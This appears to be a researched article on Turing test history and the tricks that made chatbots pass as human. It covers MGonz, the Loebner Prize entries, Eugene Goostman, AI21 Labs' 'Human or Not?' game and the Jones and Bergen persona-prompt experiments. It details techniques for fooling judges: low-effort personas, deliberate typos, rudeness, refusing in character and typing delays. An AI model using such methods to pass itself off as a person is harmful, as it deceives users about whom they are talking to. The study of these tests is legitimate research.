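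The log, which Humphrys posted as *The Full Conversation*, runs from 20:12 to 21:39 Irish time. Eight of the sixteen stock lines appear repeatedly, one of them nearly twenty times. At 20:31 the student told MGonz that it sounded like a "robot that repeats everything", but he stayed for another 68 minutes. He wondered whether two people shared the account, and whether the other party had stored the silly sayings on special keys. When he asked for Mark, the program replied that Mark had gone and left it to deal with cretins like him, which happened to support the idea of a second person. The student was doing what Weizenbaum had described, inventing reasons for odd replies while still believing he was talking to a person.

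Questions about sex kept the student in the conversation. MGonz asked when he had last had sex, and he said yesterday. It asked again, with the word "honestly", and he repeated his answer. The third time, he changed it to "over 24 hours ago". MGonz kept no record of his answers from one message to the next, and the student kept returning to the question himself. By the end he was boasting and swearing at the program, which could always reply with another insult.

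Humphrys thinks surprise was crucial. People who enter a Turing test contest expect some machines, but nobody who messaged a student on BITNET in 1989 expected one. To illustrate the effect using Bayes' rule and invented numbers, suppose someone messaging the student thought a program answered one account in 100,000, and that mechanical repetition is 100 times more likely from a program than from a person fooling about. After seeing the repetition, that person should still put the chance of a program at only about one in 1,000. A contest judge who starts at even odds and sees the same repetition should be 99% sure of a machine.

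He gives two further reasons. Insults and questions about sex stir up emotions that stop people from thinking about who is at the other end, and people express those emotions more freely in private, since no contest judge would discuss his sex life in front of the others. He believes that well-written replies mattered far more than clever programming. As a later example he cites Jenny18, a bot that posed as a young woman looking for sexual chat on a chat network in 2001 and 2002. Its author, Jake Kaufman, who had written 500 versions of "Huh?" and "I don't understand", told him that people "subsist mainly on short utterances". MGonz had no such variety, and its repetition nearly gave it away.

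Conversations with people who knew MGonz was a program provide some evidence for the role of surprise. Friends who knew had short, silly conversations with it. Visitors also knew when other people put it on the web in the late 1990s, and one typed "you are simply responding to stimuli" at it three times. But these users differed from the Iowa student in other ways too, and nobody assigned people to know or not know.

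The student was also unusual among the people MGonz surprised. Several other friends and strangers reached the program without warning and backed off at once. They may have spotted a machine or simply disliked the rudeness, and the logs don't show which. One conversation, picked because it was the best, shows that this can happen but not how often. The student also never gave a verdict. Humphrys never learned who he was, so nobody could ask him whether he was sure his partner was human or was partly playing along, as his remark that it was "becoming fun" might suggest. Humphrys explains on his 1995 web page, *How my program passed the Turing Test*, that he first meant the title as a joke.

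Humphrys also points out that a log of an online conversation is good evidence of what a program can do only if readers can trust that no human helped. His set-up let him send commands from another computer, so he could have inserted his own replies among the program's without the other person knowing.

### The Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize was the first regular contest for programs like these. Its sponsor, Hugh Loebner, offered $100,000 for a program that passed, and the first contest was held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement and without special knowledge of computing, talked to six programs and four people. Each judge ranked the ten witnesses from least to most human and marked the point where they thought the programs ended and the people began. A program would win the grand prize if its median rank beat that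 of at least one person. If none did, the best program won $2,000.

The organisers knew that the programs could not pass in open conversation, so they gave each witness a single topic. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won with the topic of whimsical conversation, which suited the program because a whimsical person is allowed to make no sense. The program matched keywords and printed sayings and jokes, often adding an empty question such as "How does that make you feel?" In a later contest, a judge asked it who Muddy Waters was, and it replied with a quip about people who drink only water. When the judge asked it to explain, it said, "What can't be cured must be endured."

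The computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticized the Loebner Prize contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). According to Hutchens, Shieber asked the winning programmer for questions that would unmask his own program, and every one he suggested broke the contest's rules. Restricting the topic takes away the judge's main advantage, the freedom to choose questions that separate a person from a machine. Shieber also argued that people find patterns in chaos, so they mistake a non sequitur for whimsy. He thought a prize advances a technology only when its goal is clear and just beyond present reach. The Loebner Prize met neither condition, and he thought it would reward quick tricks.

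The organisers lifted the restriction in 1995. The programs did much worse, partly because the judges could now ask trick questions or type gibberish, and partly because the judges all worked in the computer industry, most as journalists. PC Therapist still won. Second place went to a program by Thomas Whalen, who instead limited the conversation through his choice of character, a barely literate cleaner who worked nights, and so did not read newspapers or watch evening television. Whalen also gave the cleaner a story about a boss who wrongly suspected him of stealing a radio, so that judges would ask about that.

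Judges preferred to raise their own subjects. When a question fell outside the story, Whalen's program answered "Beats me" or "Huh?" He thought he lost to PC Therapist because he refused to use non sequiturs, which he concluded judges tolerated better than admissions of ignorance. This is only an informed guess, since it rests on one contest and two programs that differed in many ways. Still, it suggests that low-effort replies should not all be treated alike. "Huh?" worked for Jenny18 with men who wanted to believe in her, but worked poorly on journalists looking for a machine.

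Jason Hutchens, then at the University of Western Australia, tried to win the contest with HeX, a program he wrote in one month, to show that the contest was flawed. He read the transcripts of earlier contests and found that the surest sign of a program was word-for-word repetition, so HeX never used the same reply twice. He also found that longer replies seemed more human than curt ones, the reverse of Kaufman's view. Curt replies in a 1990s contest were typical of a program that had failed to understand, and the verbose assistants that make curtness seem human today did not yet exist.

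HeX deals with each sentence by trying a series of methods in turn:

1. It looks for keywords and prints a prepared reply that it has not used yet.
2. It checks for common tricks, such as sums or made-up words, and answers them with a joke.
3. It generates a sentence at random from word patterns in a large body of text, and uses it if it contains at least two of the judge's keywords.
4. It turns the judge's own words into a non sequitur, using one of several hundred templates. "What is a glooble?" becomes "I don't know what a glooble is".
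5. If all of this fails, it accuses the judge of bad grammar or something similar.

Hutchens's program often refuses to answer, with a bit of cheek. Asked what it does for a living, it says that it knows but won't tell. Asked why, it replies, "Does there have to be a reason?" Hutchens took the idea of giving it moods from Charles Platt, a writer who was one of the human witnesses in the 1994 contest. Judges had rated Platt the most human of all, which he put down to having been irritable and openly rude to them. Humphrys had programmed the same behaviour into MGonz.

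HeX won the 1996 contest. Hutchens argued that if a month's work could beat programs that others had built over years, something was wrong with the contest. The win supports him on the narrow point that preparation for these judges counted for more than years of development. It is weaker evidence of how human HeX seemed, since HeX only had to outrank the other programs. The following year he entered SEPO, which he considered much more powerful, and it came second. Hutchens's *how megahal works*, written for his 1998 entry, describes people on the web who spent hours talking to a program that mostly produced gibberish, and who remembered the occasional answers that fit by pure coincidence.

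### Eugene Goostman

In 2014 newspapers around the world announced that a program had passed the Turing test. The program, Eugene Goostman, had convinced 10 of 30 judges (33%) that it was human in a contest run by the University of Reading. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30%, based on Turing's forecast. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy who had a pet guinea pig and wrote English as a second language.

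Popular Science's *Did A Chatbot Really Pass The Turing Test?* (2014) lists the chatbot's habits as dodging questions, changing the subject, giving vague answers, repeating things back and sometimes talking nonsense. The writer and cartoonist Maki Naro, who had chatted with it, objected that its persona explained these faults away, since a 13-year-old foreign boy might not know much and might misunderstand. Naro called this insulting to teenagers and to people who speak English as a second language, since plenty of both can hold a conversation. He compared the trick with MGonz, whose victim blamed the program's faults on a nasty character.

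The objection is right about how the persona works. But even if a 13-year-old Ukrainian would make the same errors, so that they aren't evidence either way, the judge can still ask how likely the organisers were to recruit such a boy. If one human witness in a hundred were a foreign child and the program always claimed to be one, the claim alone would multiply the odds of a machine by a hundred. The persona succeeds with judges who consider whether the replies fit the boy but forget to ask how likely he is to be in the contest. Turing's game does not forbid such a persona, and his remark about "all sorts of tricks" arguably allows it.

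The 33% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only thirty judges. The program's long-run pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. A program that fools only 25% of judges in the long run would fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five. When several programs compete, the chance that at least one gets lucky is higher.

A pass rate also means little unless we know how often the same judges called real people human. Suppose the program's pass rate was the headline 33%. If the judges called 90% of people human, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.7, and they could tell people from the program rather well. If they called only 50% of people human, d′ was about 0.4, and they could hardly tell them apart.

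### People taken for machines

A judge at the first Loebner contest also made a well-known mistake in the other direction, classing one of the four people as a machine. She was an expert on Shakespeare, and the judge's reason, as Hutchens quotes it, was that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The judge expected a computer to hold a great many facts, which the chatbots of 1991 did not. The format made the error easier because she was allowed to talk only about Shakespeare, which she knew unusually well, and a judge could at least imagine a program with a database on one narrow subject.

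She had answered helpfully and well, as Turing asked of the human witness. Platt, who was rude and irritable, was judged the most human three years later. The two cases suggest that judges' expectations of machines can lead them to take a good answer as a sign of a machine and bad manners as a sign of a person. But these are two people in different contests with different judges, and the explanation of Platt's success comes from Platt himself.

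Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organised the contest that Eugene Goostman won, collected more such errors in *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (2015). The paper gives full transcripts from tests held at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth, in which judges took hidden people for machines. Warwick and Shah call this the confederate effect ("confederate" is a common name for the human witness). They examined each conversation for what might have misled the judge and advised designers to avoid the same turns of conversation. Because they chose only transcripts that contain the error, the collection can suggest how such mistakes arise but not how common they are, which would require every verdict on every human witness.

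### Saying nothing

One early Loebner entrant made his program type so slowly that each judge had time for only one or two questions. Hutchens lists this among several devious ways to restrict the conversation. It may be the most efficient, because it needs no persona and works against any question. In the last section's model, even a competent judge who sees only one reply does barely better than chance.

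Total silence is the extreme case. *Taking the fifth amendment in Turing's imitation game* (Warwick and Shah, 2017) presents transcripts from the pair's contests in which a hidden witness did not reply at all. The title refers to the American right to refuse to testify against oneself. In each case the judge could not say for certain which witness was the machine, and so failed to make the right identification. Warwick concluded that this is a serious flaw in the test, because a stone could pass it in the same way.

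Whether a silent machine passes depends on the scoring rules. A judge who may answer "unsure" will often do so when there is nothing to read, so the machine will often pass if the organisers count every failure to identify it as a success. If they count only verdicts of "human", it passes only when the judge gives it the benefit of the doubt.

Silence also helps a machine pass only while machines are rarely silent. Human witnesses sometimes fail to reply too, because a connection breaks or they misunderstand the instructions. Suppose this happens with 2% of them. If machines fail equally often, silence is no evidence either way. But if a programmer enters a machine that never replies, silence is 50 times as likely from the machine as from a person. A judge who knows this and starts at even odds can be 98% sure that a silent witness is the machine.

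If the rules of a three-party test guarantee one human and one machine and require a choice, the judge does not need to know these frequencies. The judge can spend the whole session questioning the witness who talks. If that witness is clearly a person, the silent one must be the machine.

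## Typos, rudeness and people posing as bots in a mass online game

The early contests put each program in front of a few dozen judges at most, too few to compare one trick with another. In April 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened its online game, "Human or Not?", to the public, and players made over ten million guesses in the first month. Some of their chat partners were bots and the rest were other players, so the game recorded how often players mistook bots for people and each other for bots.

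### Two minutes and a hundred characters

Each chat lasted two minutes. Players and bots took strict turns, and each message was limited to 100 characters and 20 seconds. This left time for four or five messages a side, so a player judged a stranger on at most 500 characters, or about ninety words. Jannai and colleagues, who built the game, wanted short waits and constant suspense. They required no registration, accepted only Latin letters and emojis, and let people play as often as they liked. A moderation service filtered the bots' messages and ended the chat if it flagged something a player typed.

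These limits push everyone towards low-effort replies. A person with 20 seconds can't write much, nor can a language model that would normally produce a tidy paragraph, so brevity no longer helps tell them apart. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, object that the rigid turns and limits made people and machines look artificially alike. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, point out that every player was both judge and witness, and so had to spend some of those few messages trying to show they were human.

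### The bots' instructions

The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and the company's own Jurassic-2. Each bot had a persona prompt with a name, age, job, home town and temperament. Maria, for example, was a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who spoke poor English and was bad at maths. She was supposed to be witty and sassy, use slang, make spelling mistakes, leave out capital letters, refuse to answer factual questions and write short messages "without asking too many questions". If she decided her partner was a bot, she was supposed to confront them, which put the player on the defensive.

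Maria resembles Eugene Goostman, the program that posed as a Ukrainian boy, because her character excuses in advance the mistakes that might expose her. Other instructions prepared bots for questions that players were likely to ask. Henry, a vet in Honolulu, rudely sent anyone with a factual question to Google. His prompt included the local time, weather, headlines and popular tweets so that he could discuss the day's events. A few characters were jokes, such as a Moses who threatened to send locusts and insisted that he had never had horns. The designers also delayed the bots' replies to imitate typing, and programmed some bots to leave if the player was offensive or the chat became repetitive.

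Some tests still exposed bots. Those that claimed to speak only English often responded correctly to a message in another language. Bots also struggled to spell words backwards, because a language model processes text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

Jannai and colleagues published no separate pass rates for their characters, models or writing styles, or for short or evasive replies, so it is unclear whether terse Maria fooled more players than Moses did. Jones and Bergen tested one of the published prompts, using GPT-4, in a public game with five-minute chats and separate roles for judge and witness. Judges called it human in 21% of 43 games, so its long-run pass rate there was plausibly between 11% and 35%. The average for all bots in "Human or Not?" was 40%. The better format may have helped the judges, but this comparison uses a single prompt, and Jones and Bergen report that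 their judges leaned towards answering "AI".

### What 68% correct amounts to

Players were right about 73% of human partners and 60% of bots, or 68% overall, which gives a d′ of about 0.87. The criterion, their leaning towards one answer, is

c = −½ [z(0.73) + z(0.40)] ≈ −0.18.

A negative value means a leaning towards "human", and this one is slight.

The three percentages also imply that about 62% of partners were human, though rounding in the published figures allows anything from 54% to 69%. This conflicts with Jannai and colleagues' statement, in their discussion of limitations, that players knew at least half of their partners would be AI. If half the partners had been bots, overall accuracy would have been about 66.5%.

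Someone who answered "human" every time would therefore have been right in about 62% of games, only six points below the actual players. Players were especially unreliable when they answered "bot". Out of every 100 chats, about 38 were with bots, and players caught 23 of them. The other 62 were with people, and players mistook 17 of them for bots. So roughly four in ten of the partners they called bots were people.

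In AI21 Labs' game, 32% of guesses were wrong, which the company's press release (AI21 Labs, 2023) reported as "32% of people can't tell the difference between a human and AI". If some players could always tell and the rest guessed at random, 64% of guesses would have to be random to produce that many errors. More likely, most players had a little skill and sometimes guessed wrong.

Differences between countries are hard to interpret for a similar reason. AI21 Labs reports that in the first two million conversations, players in France were right 71.3% of the time and players in India 63.5%. People were easier to identify than bots, so players in a country who met more human partners would score higher even if they were no more skilled. Shared jokes may also have helped players in France. One of the most popular messages in the whole game was "t'as les cramptés?", a reference to a TikTok trend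 popular in France at the time.

The score was low partly because each player saw so little text. If a partner's four or five messages were independent and equally informative, each would have had a d′ of about 0.4. At the same pace, a five-minute chat would then raise the best possible accuracy from 67% to about 75% when partners are equally likely to be human or bot. The real gain would probably be smaller, since messages from the same partner resemble each other.

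### Typos

Many players believed that bots did not make spelling mistakes, so they took a typo as a sign that their partner was human. The bots' prompts exploited this belief. In 26,000 conversations with a bot in which someone commented on spelling, players identified the bot 54.7% of the time, compared with the usual 60%. Jannai and colleagues suggest that players in these conversations had noticed a mistake, pointed it out and concluded that their partner was human.

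With this many conversations, the five-point gap is not due to chance, but typos may not be its cause. Bots told to misspell usually had other instructions too, such as using slang and avoiding capitals, and any of these could have made them convincing. The published figures also don't show how players did with human partners when spelling came up. If they recognised about 77% of people in those chats, instead of the usual 73%, they were as good as usual at telling people from bots and were just more inclined to say "human".

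### Rudeness, politeness and forbidden requests

For several other kinds of behaviour, Jannai and colleagues report accuracy with both human and bot partners, which makes it possible to separate skill at telling them apart from a bias toward one answer. The table gives these figures for the player who is guessing, and its last column shows how often that player's human partners called them human.

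| What the guessing player did | Right about humans | Right about bots | d′ | Criterion | Partners called the player human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 73% | 60% | 0.87 | −0.18 | 73% |
| Used rude or vulgar language | 76.2% | 63.6% | 1.06 | −0.18 | 86.7% |
| Was very polite | 80.9% | 52.2% | 0.93 | −0.41 | 69.2% |
| Made requests that AI usually refuses | 74.8% | 64.9% | 1.05 | −0.14 | 85.1% |
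| Talked about social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | 0.97 | −0.35 | not reported |
| Used AI-like phrases | 80.5% | 54.6% | 0.98 | −0.37 | 75.3% |

All five groups have a higher d′ than the average player. This may be because players who did something distinctive enough to count were having fuller conversations, while the average includes chats in which someone typed "hi" and left. That is more plausible than politeness and rudeness both sharpening judgement. Small differences in d′ between these groups are therefore weak evidence about strategy.

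Players correctly identified people who used rude language as human 86.7% of the time, nearly 14 points above average. Bots that used rude language passed as human 47.9% of the time, compared with 40% for bots overall. Players could still tell vulgar people from vulgar bots at least as well as usual, with a d′ of about 1.2. It is reasonable to treat vulgarity as a sign of a person if people are vulgar more often than bots, but the white paper does not give those rates.

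Jannai and colleagues did not assign rudeness at random, so it may partly result from the conversation rather than cause the verdict. Some players insulted their partners to see whether they would insult them back. A bot that swore in reply passed that test, so its success may be due more to the test than to any general effect of swearing. The moderation service also removed the worst language, so "vulgar" here means only what got past the filter. *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (2024), an experiment that varied a bot's manners, found no advantage for rudeness. Judges called the unpleasant bot human 52% of the time and the pleasant one 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

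Very polite players were harder to recognise, and their human partners identified only 69.2% of them. This drop from 73% is much smaller than the gain from rudeness. Some of it may come from players who were polite because they were pretending to be chatbots, whom the published categories do not separate from people with good manners. The drop still fits what players told one another about the game. Amos Meron, who created it, told VentureBeat that people now assume "most things humans do online may be rude", and that their experience of bots had mostly been of something like customer service.

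Polite players also identified bots correctly only 52.2% of the time, but they were unusually good at recognising people. Their d′ was slightly above average, and they missed bots because they guessed "human" more often. Perhaps people who trust strangers are more polite to them, or players became polite once they had decided that their partner was a person.

Players could also try to prove they were human by asking for something an assistant would refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Their partners recognised 85.1% of them as human, which makes sense because few bots had any reason to ask. The same players identified 64.9% of the bots they met, probably because some bots gave an assistant's standard refusal. But a bot can pass as human if it refuses in character. A screenshot on Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes, shows a player asking a partner to say a racial slur.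 The partner says it can't because it is Mexican, and adds "lol nice try". The player wrongly guessed that the partner was human, since a stranger might well type the same thing. The screenshot spread because the bot won, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### News, trends and personal questions

Many players asked about recent events because they knew that a language model's training stops at some date. The designers had anticipated this and gave the bots the day's headlines. When social media trends came up, players recognised human partners 79.7% of the time but caught bots only 55.4% of the time. Jannai and colleagues conclude that almost any answer about trends seems human. The table supports them in that players leaned further towards judging a partner human, with the criterion moving from −0.18 to −0.35, though sensitivity did not fall. Players took knowledge of trends as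 proof of a person, which misled them when bots had been given the news.

Personal questions did little to help players catch bots. In 650,000 conversations about relationships, 400,000 about opinions and preferences, and 13,000 about religion, players caught bots at about the usual 60% rate. The bots had invented life stories, and players couldn't check whether, say, a vet in Honolulu existed. But in 2,500 conversations about geopolitical conflicts, players caught 68% of bots. Jannai and colleagues suggest that the bots lacked up-to-date knowledge or that these subjects need more nuance. The bots may also have given themselves away because assistant training teaches models to be balanced about controversial matters.

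All these comparisons come from people who chose to play and chose what to say. The same person could play hundreds of times, and frequent players probably used different tactics from newcomers. Jannai and colleagues sorted the strategies afterwards. They acknowledge relying largely on manual annotation and interpretation, but don't explain how they extended this to hundreds of thousands of chats. They also worked for the company that built the bots and wanted the game to be entertaining. The percentages can still describe what happened in this crowd, but they can't establish that a given player would have passed more often by swearing or misspelling.

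### Players posing as bots

"As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in messages that people sent. Some players tried to pass as bots by using perfect punctuation and avoiding slang, opinions and personal details. AI21 Labs explains that many did it to see how their partner would react. The game scored players only on their own guesses, so being mistaken for a bot was not penalised. Jannai and colleagues had hidden the partner's guess from players to discourage the habit, and they later considered a ranking that would penalise players who were mistaken for bots.

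Most of these impressions were unconvincing. In an analysis of 100,000 random conversations, partners correctly judged 75.3% of the people who used AI-like phrases to be human, slightly above the average for all human players. Players caught 67.9% of the bots that used such phrases. Together, these rates give a d′ of about 1.15, so players could usually tell people imitating ChatGPT from bots that used similar phrases. Perhaps people tend to open with "As an AI" as a joke, whereas bots say it in response to an awkward request. Jannai and colleagues do not report how many of the 100,000 chats contained these phrases, so the precision of the figures is unknown.

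The players most often taken for bots used a better method. They pasted or retyped replies that bots had sent them in earlier games. Copied text has no accidental human habits in it, so these players come close to the worst case for the accuracy limit, in which some people write exactly as the bots do. However, Jannai and colleagues found this tactic by looking at the most successful impostors, and they do not say how many other players tried it and failed.

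In Jones and Bergen's 2023 game, some human witnesses pretended to be an AI even though the rules told them to convince the judge that they were human. Judges sometimes cited this behaviour as their reason for a verdict of "human". *The Turing Game*, which launched publicly at a festival in September 2024, has a different goal. Two people and a bot chat together, and the people try to find each other, so a person who poses as a bot works against their own side.

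Pretending to be a chatbot has since become a form of entertainment. NPR's *Millions of people are pretending to be AI chatbots* (2026) describes Your AI Slop Bores Me, a website where people have 75 seconds to answer other people's requests as if they were an AI. Its creator counted more than 25 million visitors in about a month. Everyone there knows that the answers come from people, but visitors to the comedian Ben Palmer's imitation ChatGPT sites often did not know that he was answering them himself. By his account, he told one visitor that the site was a joke and that he was too lazy to write the article they wanted. The visitor replied, "This is no joke", and kept asking for help. MGonz's partner in 1989 had explained away signs of a machine because he expected a person, and Palmer's visitor made the opposite mistake even after Palmer told them the truth.

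### The double bluff

Once players know that people pose as bots, a bot's bad replies can look like a person's pretence. Jannai and colleagues found that when a bot's message made no sense and seemed "too dumb", players often decided that it came from a person pretending to be a bot. They don't report how often players made this mistake. AI21 Labs reports that with practice, players came to associate "Bot-y" behaviour with people rather than bots.

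This can be a reasonable inference that goes wrong because of one bad estimate. Suppose a player thinks that 3% of people send deliberate nonsense and that a modern language model does so only 1% of the time. With 62% human partners, a nonsensical message should raise the player's estimate that the partner is human to 83%. Now suppose that these particular bots, with their odd characters and 100-character limit, actually send nonsense 5% of the time. The correct estimate is then 49%. The player is right about the trolls and wrong about the bots. (All the rates here are invented.)

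The double bluff works best for a bot that is bad in an unfamiliar way. Bots that produced familiar chatbot phrases got caught more often than average, as the 67.9% figure shows. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 game, the 1960s program ELIZA passed 22% of the time, more than GPT-3.5 did with any of its prompts, and some judges said it was "too bad" to be a current AI. ELIZA's pass rate was 15% in judges' first games and about 24% in later ones. This would fit judges learning the double bluff with experience, but only 39 of the games were first games, so the difference could easily be luck.

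Jones and Bergen found that judges' accuracy rose with the number of games they had played, for human and AI witnesses alike. Their game revealed the witness's identity at the end of each round, so a judge who fell for the double bluff would find out. Players of "Human or Not?" also learned whether they had guessed correctly, but four or five messages give a player little chance to work out which part of a conversation misled them.

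### Later versions of the game

AI21 Labs' experiment has ended, and a successor with the same name, Human or Not, and the same two-minute format now runs at a different address. It lists GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Flash among its models. In *What Happened to the Humanornot Original Website?*, a post on the successor's blog, Galolo (2026) stresses that it is not the same research project. He also passes on a complaint from players of the original that people often acted like bots on purpose while the bots imitated casual human mistakes. In another post, Galolo describes the current bots answering a sum with "idk do I look like a calculator?" The site has published no accuracy figures to compare with those from 2023.

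Rahimov and colleagues repeated the two-minute format with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. When a prompt gave the model a persona, 18 of the 41 people who chatted with it (44%) identified it as an AI. Without the persona, 28 of 41 did (68%). They then ran a five-minute version in which the judge talked to a person and the model side by side, and both people earned a bonus if the judge was right. Judges identified the model in 22 of 31 games (71%) with the persona and in 27 of 29 (93%) without it.

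The persona figures do not establish Rahimov and colleagues' conclusion that the richer format helps people detect machines. Every partner in the two-minute chats was a bot, so nobody knows how often those judges would have called a person human. If they had done so about 82% of the time, their d′ would have been about 0.8, the same as in the side-by-side game. The increase from 44% to 71% could then come entirely from making judges choose between two witnesses, which prevents them from calling both human. The experiment also changed the time limit, the instructions and the payment at the same time. It does show that a persona prompt can make even a tiny model pass more than half the time in a two-minute chat.

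In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models together in rooms of four for three minutes, with everyone acting as both judge and witness. In their trial with 17 people and 19 models, participants sometimes mistook models for people. Participants appeared under assigned names, so they had little to go on except style and content.

Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, studied middle-school pupils who already had something in common. In their game, DoppelBot, three to five pupils chat anonymously with an equal number of bots in 100-second rounds, and each bot impersonates one of the pupils. A bot first decides whether to reply, then drafts an answer and rewrites it in the style of that pupil's own messages, turning "No, I am the real Carlos" into "nah fam its me fr fr". After each round the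 pupils vote, and a majority is needed to remove a suspect.

At a summer camp, pupils got better at finding the bots over two days, even though the researchers gave the bots more personal details on the second day, including favourite slang. At first the pupils relied mainly on how messages were written. Later they turned to what they knew about one another and to things a program without a body could not have done. The study was small, and the pupils were also getting used to the game, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the change of strategy. Still, a bot can copy someone's slang more easily than it can know what happened at lunch. The strangers in "Human or Not?" had no shared experiences of this kind to ask about, and the nearest substitute, a TikTok trend, was something their bots could look up.

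## Controlled tests of language models told to make little effort

The figures from "Human or Not?" can't show that a careless style made a bot pass. Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, ran more controlled experiments. They wrote the machines' instructions, randomly chose who met a person and who met a machine, and from 2024 registered their predictions before collecting any data. The machines that did best were those told to write little, know little and not care much about winning.

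### The two-party tests of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 test ran on a public website that people found through social media. Jones and Bergen combined GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with different prompts and settings to make 45 machine witnesses, and analysed 4,730 chats of up to five minutes. Judges called real people human 66% of the time. The best prompt, code-named Dragon, gave GPT-4 a pass rate of 49.7% over 855 chats, and the worst gave it 6%. ELIZA passed 22% of the time, and GPT-3.5 with its best prompt passed 20% of the time.

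Chance could easily produce that two-point gap, but it is odd that such a simple program did about as well as a language model. ELIZA had none of the wordiness and helpfulness that judges associated with chatbots. Its stock replies also contained almost no claims, so judges had few mistakes to catch.

In three small experiments, Jones and Bergen changed only the number of spelling and grammar errors they asked for. Asking for more errors raised the pass rate each time. Dragon, which asked for some errors, passed 50% of the time, compared with 35% for a version that asked for few. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the website sent most players to the witnesses that were already doing well, so a witness that was unlucky early on had little chance to recover. The version that asked for few errors had only 57 chats.

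Sounding careless helped only up to a point. Dragon was a toned-down version of a more informal prompt that had passed 39% of the time. Judges who called a witness a machine said it was too formal or informal, or too wordy or terse. The prompt alone was not enough, since GPT-3.5 passed in only 14% of 28 chats with Dragon.

The 2024 experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, fixed several weaknesses of the website. The experimenters recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and each played once. GPT-4 used an updated Dragon prompt and passed 54% of the time. GPT-3.5 passed 50% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

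Whether GPT-4 passed the test depends on the threshold. Judges took it for human 54% of the time, which is statistically no different from chance but clearly below the 67% for people. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well judges could tell the two apart, of about 0.34, compared with 1.2 for ELIZA. Judges could therefore distinguish GPT-4 from a person, but only slightly. Under the standard signal detection model, the same judges comparing the two side by side would pick GPT-4 as the human about 40% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues describe a replication with students and the newer GPT-4o, in which judges identified the machine in only about a quarter of 63 chats.

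*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* also shows how the same manner can convince one judge that a witness is human and make another suspicious. Judges often gave an informal tone or spelling mistakes as their reason for calling a witness human. When they decided that a witness was a machine, whether it was a person, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, their most common reasons were that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. One judge was 100% confident that a real person was an AI because the replies were slow and the person wouldn't name the place where they grew up. Another was just as confident that GPT-4 was human because it "Took a while ti Google Addis ababa". The experimenters had added that delay so that the model would not reply faster than anyone can type.

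### A person and a machine side by side

The three-party tests appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university, then repeated the study with 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge had a split screen with a chat on each side and up to five minutes to decide. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and nobody could send two in a row. Judges did not learn after each round whether they had been right.

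After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes. The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without a persona prompt, GPT-4o without one, and ELIZA. Each judge met four of them: GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, either GPT-4.5 or LLaMa without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o.

Jones and Bergen registered their pass criterion in advance, so they could not choose it to fit the results. A model passed if judges did not identify the human paired with it significantly more often than chance, provided that they did so when the human was paired with ELIZA. The transcripts are public, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses them to test language models as judges.

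### The persona prompt, line by line

Every language model in the study received a prompt containing the rules that human witnesses saw, a description of the chat window, recent news, and facts that participants would have in common, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses. Models without a persona were otherwise told only to convince the judge that they were human. Nearly every line of the persona prompt makes the witness appear to put in less effort.

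| Instruction or setting | What it does in a chat |
|---|---|
| Be an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture | Gives a reason for reserved or dull answers |
| Don't try hard to convince the judge | Stops the model from arguing eagerly that it is human |
| Keep most answers under five words | Leaves little text to examine and few claims to contradict |
| Leave out full stops and apostrophes | Removes the neat punctuation of an assistant |
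| Know little about the world | Defeats questions that catch a machine by its knowledge |
| Wait before each message (set in the software) | Hides how fast the model writes |

If a machine gave four replies in a game and each was five words long, the judge would have about twenty words from it. A witness who writes normally gives the judge more than that, but a reserved human may not give much more.

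The delay also favours short replies. In the 2023 version, the software waited one second plus 0.3 seconds per character, plus a random amount. Before the random part, a 20-character reply took 7 seconds and a 300-character one took 91 seconds, nearly a third of a five-minute game. In 2026 the delay also depended on the length of the incoming message. Long replies would have made a machine seem slow and left less time for the judge's next question, while short ones could keep the conversation at an ordinary pace.

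The persona comes from the 2023 prompt, which describes the attitude behind the style more explicitly. Jones and Bergen told the model to just be itself and see what happens, to find it funny to have to defend being human, and not to use a full sentence where a word or two would do. They also warned it against overusing slang and misspellings, especially at the start, because it did not know the other person yet. The warnings matter because judges had caught witnesses whose informality looked forced.

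News coverage has mixed up the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* attributes the result to "pretending to be dumber" and lists typos and bad maths among the instructions, but those two instructions come from the 2023 and 2024 prompts.

Jones and Bergen chose this persona after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven language models. The best performer in a small trial usually looks better than it is, but they then tested the persona on new participants, so the later win rates avoid that bias. They added or removed the persona only as a whole, so the results can't separate the effect of five-word answers from that of slang, professed ignorance or a lack of eagerness.

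### Win rates in five-minute games

| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
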